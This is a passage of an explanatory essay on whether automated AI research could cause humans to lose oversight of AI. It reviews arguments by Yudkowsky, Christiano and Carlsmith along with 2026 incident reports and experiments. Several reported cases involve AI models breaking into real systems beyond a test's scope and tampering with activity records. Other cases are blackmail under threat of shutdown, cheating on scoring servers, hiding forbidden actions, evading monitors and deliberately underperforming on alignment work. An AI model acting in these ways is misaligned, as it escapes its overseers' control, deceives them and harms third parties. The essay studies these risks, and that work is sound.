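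Human writing also describes plenty of conquest and fraud, and includes many stories in which an AI turns on its makers. Bensinger adds that a system can imitate people without being like them, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. The more a company trains a model by rewarding results, the less the model's behaviour has to resemble the text it was first trained on. Steven Byrnes expects the most capable systems to come eventually from an algorithm that doesn't imitate people. If he is right, nobody can count on those systems inheriting human values from human writing.

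Another reply is that companies can split long projects into short tasks. A system that has until Friday to make some code run 10% faster would gain almost nothing from spending the week acquiring influence. Ngo suggested training systems only on work lasting hours or days, so that they would lose track of what they were doing if they tried to pursue anything for a month. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits would reduce the danger, but not enough to make the work safe.

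A person or an AI still has to decide what the short tasks are and how they fit together. If a person does it, progress is limited by how fast that person can think. If an AI manager does it, the manager has the long-term goal even though none of the workers do. Bensinger points out that a goal can emerge from several systems interacting, and that people who pass messages between them may not understand what they are helping to bring about. Companies also want agents that can work for longer without help.

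### Research without goals

A system could perhaps be superhuman at research without pursuing any goals. Eric Drexler makes a version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a piece of software. Developing new services also consists of such jobs, so AI research could become fully automatic, and progress could speed up sharply, without anyone building a single agent that has goals in the world at large. In that case, premise 4 would be false even though premise 2 was true.

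In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Its developers would train it to describe what is likely to be true, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. It could help human scientists and also act as a guardrail on AI agents. If an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

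Yudkowsky argued to Ngo in 2021 that a system able to plan becomes an agent as soon as somebody acts on its outputs. Ngo had described a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this could exist and would be less dangerous. But he said that if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation and carried out its plan, the result would be the same as if the system had been pursuing the outcome itself. He compared the planner to an AI that only drives red cars but has everything it needs to drive blue ones.

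This is a good answer to the claim that a planner is safe because it only writes text, but it is less effective against the Scientist AI, which estimates what will happen and doesn't choose among plans. A careful group could use the Scientist AI for years without turning it into an agent, but with a few lines of code, someone less careful could ask it about a million possible actions and carry out whichever looked most likely to achieve their aim. The proposal might therefore keep the system itself from having bad aims without stopping people from building an agent around it.

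Bensinger also doubts that research ability can be separated from goals. A scientist has to direct nearly all of their thinking to the few questions that bear on the problem, and he argues that it will be hard to keep a system this strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about everything else. Chess programs are a partial counterexample, because they search very selectively but pursue no goals beyond the board. But unlike a scientist, a chess program never has to decide which facts about the outside world matter.

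All these proposals face the problem that there is a market for agents. The leading companies already let their models use computers and carry out experiments, because customers and researchers want finished work more than advice. A safe system without goals would be adopted only if it were nearly as useful as an agent or if a government required it.

### What current models do

Most evidence from present systems is about models well below the level premise 4 refers to. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current models "pretty well aligned". He thought it a close call whether he would rather trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person, but he remained very worried about later systems.

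Incidents in 2026 gave more reason for concern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. In many of those transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything, so dividing by the total wouldn't give a useful rate.

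A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a better idea of how often this happens when a model has the chance. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet with its usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Milder cases occur in everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of one of its own tools.

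Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the hacking incidents to poor security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since the model hacked somebody else's computer as a useful step towards its assigned goal. The incident also weakens the case for short tasks, because the model only had to retrieve one piece of data, which is about as bounded as a task can be. A bounded task limits how much power is useful, but it doesn't make a system respect other people's property while completing it.

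On the other hand, these models were pursuing goals that people had given them, and a model that has finished a narrow task has no further use for what it took. In the four misconfigured tests, the models received false information that may explain part of their behaviour, and a system with a better grasp of its situation might not have made the same mistake. The attempts to cover up forbidden actions that Lindsey (2026) mentions in *Interpretability team priorities update* are more worrying, because Cotra's argument predicts concealment if training penalises only the misbehaviour that people notice.

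### How far good training carries over

Developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet, so it matters greatly whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation extends to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They placed the models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, an AI about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material.

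| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, a person asks for advice and the model only talks, whereas in the test the model itself faces the dilemma and can act. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on near copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the material. This result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

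Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think the models had been falling back on what they had learned about AI from science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

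These results support the reply from human text, since they suggest that a model can take on something like a character and carry it into unfamiliar situations. They are also evidence that training can teach a model more than how to pass the tests it has practised on. However, training on near copies of the test lowered the score on those dilemmas without improving behaviour on separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Neel Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had also learned to recognise tests.

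Seven months later, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which some training generalized and some didn't. A company that uses many kinds of training may find that most of it doesn't generalize. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the successful methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Unless it made an exception for Mythos 5, those methods were not enough to prevent what happened in the UK institute's test.

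Results from outside Anthropic are similarly mixed. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve the other models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

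None of these experiments involved a system that could have won a conflict with people. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations "dangerous inputs" if going rogue is a real option and would succeed. Developers can test a model on safe inputs as often as they like. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. This estimate doesn't cover different situations, such as dangerous inputs, and a system may not meet a dangerous input until it has become far more capable.

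AI systems kept behaving well through the large change from giving advice to taking action. Gaining the ability to take control is a different sort of change, because a system that behaved well only to avoid being caught might then stop. Until then, its test results would look the same as those of a system that cared about people.

The failures don't settle the question for stronger systems either. More capable models may understand better what people want, and some of the misbehaviour seen today looks like confusion. But better understanding helps only if the system is trying to do what people want, and it would also help a system trying to mislead its graders. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged this, which is the situation Cotra describes. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized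 models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Repeating the advice experiment on a series of models of different capability would at least show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as capability increases.

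## How humans could lose oversight of automated research

A misaligned system does limited harm if people notice the problem and can still correct it. Premise 5 is that they won't do so in time. Automated research makes noticing and correcting problems harder, because people would hand over work that includes building, testing and monitoring the next AI systems.

### Degrees of loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" can mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), distinguishes three degrees based on how much harm people suffer and how hard it is to stop. Apollo Research tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

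- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to stop. For example, a coding agent wiped an entire production database although its instructions were to change nothing.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one published scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
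- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Eight of those were cases of bounded loss of control and four were cases of strict loss of control.

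Measuring harm in money can miss a loss of control. If AI systems ran the economy well but people could no longer overrule them, there might be no economic loss, yet this would be the permanent loss of control that the five premises lead to. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because it is too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, including futures in which people survive but are completely marginalised. This distinction suits the argument better, but it is hard to apply in advance because people may not know which case they are in until they try to regain control.

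### More output than people can read

Lermen estimates how much work people would have to supervise at a company with 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 860 billion tokens a day

The comparison is with 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day

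If each token counts as a word, the agents produce about 10,000 times as much as the readers can read, and reading all of it would take ten million people. Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's stock of AI hardware, which has been doubling every seven months. After four years, or nearly seven doublings, the company would need more than a billion readers. More efficient software would widen the gap further.

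People can read a random sample of transcripts instead of all of them, but how well this works depends on how common the misbehavior is. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts a day and people read 100 of them. If agents misbehave in 1% of transcripts, the readers have a 63% chance of seeing a case on the first day and will almost certainly see one within a week. If agents misbehave in only ten transcripts a day, the readers will wait nearly three years on average to see a case, so a small sample would probably miss a rare act of sabotage.

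Companies could check much more than they do now. People at Anthropic read roughly 50 transcripts a week, and a few more full-time readers could multiply that number.

### Attention and expertise

People also check a system's work less carefully once it has been right most of the time. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, where people double-check less after the first few rounds of good results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions probably hold at AI companies, where the work is hard to check and many of the staff believe in the product.

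Even an attentive reviewer has to know what bad work looks like. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems as they withdraw from the research. There is some evidence of lost expertise from medicine, where clinicians in one study became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. That decline is modest, and detecting tumours is a narrower skill than research judgement. But those clinicians had learned to do the job without AI. The loss may be larger among researchers who join a company after agents have taken over the debugging and never learn to do it themselves. Companies could make them practise without AI, much as airlines make pilots practise for emergencies, but this would take research time that a company in a race may not want to give up.

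### AI that checks AI

If people can't read the work, AI has to read it for them. Automated overseers would have to shorten the output of Lermen's agents 10,000-fold for 1,000 people to have time to read it, which is like summarising a 100,000-word novel in ten words. People would then depend almost entirely on what the overseers chose to report.

An overseer can learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down on the way to an answer, but this record is incomplete. Lermen reports that in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of such awareness in about 29%. An overseer that read only the text would have missed most of these cases. Lermen also worries that automated researchers seeking efficiency may adopt designs that do less of their reasoning in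 words. Performance and oversight already show signs of conflict. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra performs better but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

Adding a second overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two overseers that each catch 90% of problems will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they have the same blind spots. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, are probably closer to the second case.

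The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a study that draws on 25 expert interviews. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, personally thinks that current oversight is "pretty decent" and that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. Taylor expects oversight to become harder as models get better at subverting it, understand their situation better and do work that people struggle to follow.

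### Flaws passed to successors

Automated researchers would produce much of the training data, tests and code for the next model, so flaws in one generation could reach the next without any person putting them there. This could happen by accident, for example if a model that overrates confident answers grades its successor's work and so trains it to sound confident. Chan and colleagues also consider the possibility that misaligned systems deliberately "poison" the development of their successors.

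Small risks add up over many generations. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving good aims, the chance that they survive ten handovers is about 60%. This assumes that nobody repairs flaws along the way, although each new model is also an opportunity to do so. But a company that discovers a flaw late may have to go back several generations to remove it. Lermen points out that companies now expect to be able to return to an earlier model, retrain or pause, and that a strongly superhuman misaligned system might prevent all three.

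### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July incident a "warning shot." Agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The timing reflects badly on OpenAI's oversight. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. People can therefore fail to correct a problem that some of their colleagues have already seen.

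The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could escape human control permanently. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, and the agents were mainly trying to cheat on it. Once the company understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and quarantined the model that was mainly responsible. Under Apollo's scheme, the incident was presumably a deviation, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage close to $1.4 billion.

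*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale on which the July incident looks more serious. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any signs, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. Level 4 involves strategic concealment, measurable harm and at least three different warning signs in a single case. The July incident arguably had all of these, since the agents tried to tamper with the records of their activity, but level 4 also involves widespread incidents in ordinary use. Apollo's scale rates the incident lower because it measures damage, while this one mostly measures behaviour, which seems the better guide to what a stronger system might do.

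### Whether current systems could cause loss of control

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". For loss of control to occur, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. At the time, agents still lost track of their progress on long tasks. They also couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent the computers they would need to copy themselves.

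Part of this reasoning is now out of date. The report assumed that the length of task agents can complete doubles every seven months, but METR's latest doubling time is about half that. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company for days, which is closer to what loss of control would require than the laboratory demonstrations available in February. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that capabilities remained insufficient, but it cites the February report for this, so it adds little independent support. The judgement still seems right, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing.

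Automated research would readily give AI systems the opportunity to escape human oversight. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has little chance to copy itself or influence how its developers train the next model, but an AI researcher works with the company's computers, code and models all day. Companies could restrict its access, but the February report warns that competition may push them to spend less on these safeguards.

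### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's argument is about future systems, so the limits of current ones don't count against it. In the version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI hosts, he grants that people can learn all sorts of things from systems too weak to kill them. He doubts that this will be enough, for the following reasons:

1. Developers can safely train and test only systems whose failures they would survive.
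2. A more capable system has options that weaker systems lacked, so new problems may appear, and old ones may return after a fix that seemed to work.
3. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from the safe systems to the first dangerous one.
4. If it does not, nobody survives to learn from the failure.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the problem is impossible. He thinks people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work if they could retry as often as they liked.

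He also roughly guesses how many problems would stay hidden. One problem is that a system may change its behaviour to look better than it is and deceive its developers. With no other information, one might guess that this problem appears after about half of the others. The other half would then appear only after the system had started to deceive people, when its good behaviour was no longer reliable evidence.

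In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano argues that researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and test which methods work on them. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so good behaviour would not have to survive one enormous jump. He says researchers can study deception in advance too, and that the other problems, which they can study once they have solved deception, hardly matter if they fail to solve it.

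Later evidence supports Christiano on deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. These models were far too weak to win a conflict with people. Because deception has appeared so early, other problems have more time to appear while systems are still safe to study.

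But increasing a system's abilities gradually does not remove the critical try. Suppose a bank raises the sum it entrusts to a clerk by 1% a month. No single increase is large, yet eventually the sum is large enough for a dishonest clerk to steal it and disappear. Going slowly helps the bank if dishonest clerks tend to steal too soon, and some AI systems might also act too soon, but it helps much less against a patient clerk or AI system.

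Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that people usually solve technical problems after failures force them to. But he thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may face no pressure to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the problem "vastly harder" for institutions but affects the science less.

### How much time there would be to learn

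Christiano accepts that there may be little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and faster progress would leave even less. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months, instead of more than 40 months at today's pace. Most of that reduction comes from the later doublings.

| Doublings of software quality | At today's pace | With the acceleration |
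|---|---|---|
| First three | 13.5 months | 10.6 months |
| Middle three | 13.5 months | 4.7 months |
| Last three | 13.5 months | 2.1 months |

If the critical try came at the end of this period, the last few systems before it would be the most informative because they would most resemble the dangerous one. People would have about two months to study them, compared with more than a year at today's pace. OpenAI published its full account of the July incident 38 days after its monitoring raised the alarm. The last two doublings would take about as long, so the software could be four times better by the time a similar account appeared. If finding a problem, fixing it and checking the fix took three months, people could do this four times during the last three doublings at today's pace, but could not finish even once with the acceleration.

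These figures hold only if the returns to research effort stay well above 1. If the returns are below 1, people have more time with each new generation. AI could also speed up the investigations, although people would still need time to understand the results and decide what to do.

A company could also stop and investigate before going further. Yudkowsky expects about five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so he thinks one company's restraint would gain only limited time. But even two years would be more than ten times as long as those last three doublings. To use the time well, the company would have to stop just before the critical try, but staff who had already lost oversight of the research might not know when that was.

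## Whether the same ability could be used to make AI safe

If people have too little time to study each new system, they could have AI do it. AI that is good enough at research to be dangerous should also be good at alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A company with millions of automated researchers could assign some of them to make the next system safe, and they might be useful for this well before any AI could take control. This is probably the best reply to the argument, because it relies on premises 1 and 2 to dispute premise 5.

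Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable and another in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. He is most scared by scenarios where the first loop runs at full speed while the second still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

His goal is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. This is easier than building a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would meet that standard. He also expects any AI able to take control to be capable of such research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. There could be exceptions, such as a huge number of AIs that are skilled at politics but not at science, which might take over first and work out how to align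 their successors later.

But an AI that can do good alignment research may not do it when asked. Carlsmith worries most that people won't be able to tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, they will struggle to train an AI to do this research well and may not notice when its work is bad.

### Three kinds of alignment research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge has a measurable score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, so people can check whether a proposed fix lowers that rate. Much of the work on making AI more capable can be judged this way.

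Ordinary empirical science requires more interpretation. If a model behaves better after new training, it may have become more honest or learned to recognise the test. A single score can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different results in the next experiment. People have a good record of judging this kind of empirical work in physics and biology, and Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is similar.

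Conceptual work deals with questions that no experiment or proof can settle before people have to decide, such as which threats matter most or whether the evidence shows that a system is safe to run. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count, although it was a great conceptual advance, because it made testable predictions. In conceptual work, people can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy and politics, where disagreements last for generations. Yudkowsky has complained that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment, even though both were honest.

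People can also judge research by how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Similarly, researchers could test an AI system on problems that people can check and see whether its good work carries over to harder ones. For example, they could train a system on easy physics problems and test it on medium ones, to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark. But the system might have learned to write whatever looks right to people. On easy and medium problems, the answers that look right would be the correct ones, so the system would pass the test and could still be badly wrong on the hard problems.

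An AI system gains little by flattering its users where its work is reliably scored, and in empirical science the next experiment may expose the flattery. Flattery can work very well in conceptual research, because the only test is whether the reader is convinced. Suppose a researcher asks whether a safety plan is missing anything. The researcher can investigate any gap the system names, but if it says the plan is complete, there is nothing specific to investigate, and the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the plan is sound or the system is flattering them.

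A system that wants to sabotage the work is harder still to catch, because it can choose the mistakes that readers are least likely to notice. It can also withhold its best ideas, and even people who judged the research in front of them perfectly would not know what was missing. They could not infer much from its excellent work in other fields, because it might be deliberately doing badly only at alignment.

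Current models already have a mild form of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that these models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, above all conceptual and writing tasks. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives one likely cause, which is that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out flaws in its own work because doing so would lower its score.

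Automated research could also go wrong without flattery or sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the research must produce an overall estimate of how likely the next system is to be plotting against its developers. That estimate depends on tasks that have no clear marking criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Honest agents could therefore make undetected errors and produce safety assessments that are "compelling but catastrophically misleading".

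Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds of research first and using them to improve the checks on the third. Agents could run thousands of experiments on methods of supervision, on how training carries over to new situations, and on detecting deception. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching his goal doesn't require major untestable conceptual advances. The plan is sensible, but methods of supervision are hardest to test on conceptual questions, because researchers rarely have an agreed answer to compare results with.

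### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to give AI a whole alignment problem to solve. The problem is whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The larger model may copy the small model's mistakes, but ideally it would learn the intended task and do it better than the small model can.

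The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers used two small open models, with the student about eight times the size of the teacher. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that scored its predictions. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 97% of the gap. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

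The agents chose their own methods and experiments. One method recovered 75% of the gap by keeping only the half of the training examples where the teacher's label best fitted how the student already grouped similar examples. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

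The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, the two worked 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test. Still, their best method worked on tasks they had not practised on, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

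The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but whenever they closed one loophole, the agents found new ones.

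The researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one idea with a simple way of scoring, so a better attempt might succeed. But the failure matters more than it would in most engineering work, because the purpose of this research is to find methods that keep working as models get stronger.

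People at Anthropic chose both the problem and the scoring. They picked this problem because it has a single objective score, and Anthropic says that most alignment problems are much less neat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can automate the first of Carlsmith's three kinds of research, but it provides little direct evidence about the third. It could still help with the third kind indirectly, because if agents found a way for weak supervisors to train strong models at any task, people could use it to train agents on conceptual work that people can't mark reliably.

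Later in the year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and the gains held on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers had addressed, taking about six hours on average to do so. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

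In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of trial and error, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test gives better evidence than the April result did that such work can help with production models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models more capable.

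### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky would say that agents like these are safe to use only because they are too weak to do what matters. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues as follows:

1. A weak, harmless system doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. A sponge is harmless too.
2. So somebody has to use AI for a pivotal act that stops everyone else.
3. People can't do this now, so the system has to work out things that they could not.
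4. A system that powerful can't be safe merely because it is weak. It is safe only if its builders have already made it so.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts". If he is right, any AI that was useful enough would already be dangerous, so people would have to solve alignment before getting its help.

The third step is weaker than it looks. A million researchers of ordinary ability could do things in a year that a few hundred could not do in ten, even if none of them had ideas beyond human reach. But a million copies of an AI might be able to take control together, so running more copies makes AI both more useful and more dangerous.

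Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger gradually, without needing any single decisive action, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise have used to grow. He also considers Yudkowsky's plan dangerous, because a company powerful enough to shut down everyone else's AI could dictate terms to the world, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence.

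Christiano expects AI to generate ideas, spot problems with them and suggest changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time AI can double that pace, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. People would not have to trust it blindly, because in nearly every field checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

The 2026 experiments support his view that AI agents can be useful before they become dangerous. Agents that could not have taken control of anything found better training methods than experienced people had proposed. Wen and colleagues also say that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect checking to become harder if developers train agents only to get high scores, because the agents' ideas may become too strange for people to follow.

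Yudkowsky can accept all of this and still doubt that the results would hold on the first critical try. He doesn't think people could solve the problem on paper either, and would prefer that they stop and find ways to increase human intelligence before continuing. Christiano concedes that automated research doesn't remove the problem, since AI may fail to solve it just as people have. He claims that AI would speed up alignment and capability work together, so safety would not automatically fall behind as progress got faster.

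### Whether safety work would keep up

AI that speeds up capabilities research may not speed up alignment research to the same degree. Capabilities researchers can measure their success by benchmark scores and eventually revenue, and if they make a mistake, a training run fails and they try again. Alignment researchers often lack a score they can trust, and their worst mistakes may be impossible to undo.

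The difference can matter a great deal even if AI speeds up most safety research. Suppose a dangerous system is six years away at the present pace, and making it safe would take four years of work. Without acceleration, people finish in time. If AI makes capability work ten times faster, the system arrives in about seven months. Safety work still finishes in time if it also becomes ten times faster. But if a fifth of it is conceptual and goes no faster, Amdahl's law makes safety work only about 3.6 times faster overall, and people complete about two of the four years' work before the system arrives.

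With automated safety research, developers would have to hold the system back for about six more months to finish the work. If AI also doubled the speed of the conceptual part, six weeks would be enough. Without automated safety research, the delay would be more than three years.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicts roughly a doubling for turning vague concerns into precise questions, such as defining deception well enough to test for it. He expected AI to take over nearly all the well-specified technical work within a year, but saw no prospect of a similar leap in framing questions within 18 months. He thinks decisions about which research is worth doing will probably be automated last. He made these forecasts in March, before most of the results described here, none of which contradicts them.

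Research judgement is hard to automate in capability work too, which is some comfort. Whatever makes AI bad at choosing alignment projects may also make it bad at choosing other research projects, which would slow the acceleration. Companies also have commercial reasons to learn how to judge work that has no simple score, because they want AI that can cure diseases and plan a business. Carlsmith takes this seriously but notes that companies may automate AI research long before biology, and the better methods of judging would then arrive too late.

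Chen and colleagues have another reason to fear that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. But more serious faults may appear only after a system has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Faults that nobody has thought of yet are an even harder problem, because agents have no test to improve on.

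### Whether companies would spend the time on safety

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans both rely on using each generation of AI to help align the next. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and expresses doubt that companies will do it when the time comes.

Money probably won't stop companies from using agents for safety research at first, since an experiment that costs $18,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on hardware. Companies would give up more once agents could do most AI research, because every agent working on safety could otherwise be improving the next model, just when that work was most valuable. A company with the equivalent of a million researchers could assign 5% of them to safety and truthfully say that it had 50,000 safety researchers, far more than the field has ever had, while the other 950,000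 brought the dangerous system closer.

Companies may also favour the safety work that is easiest to measure. Agents can quickly lower a model's scores for flattery and deception, which also improves the product. Companies could be tempted to treat those scores as proof that the model is safe, even if the conceptual work needed to interpret them has hardly begun.

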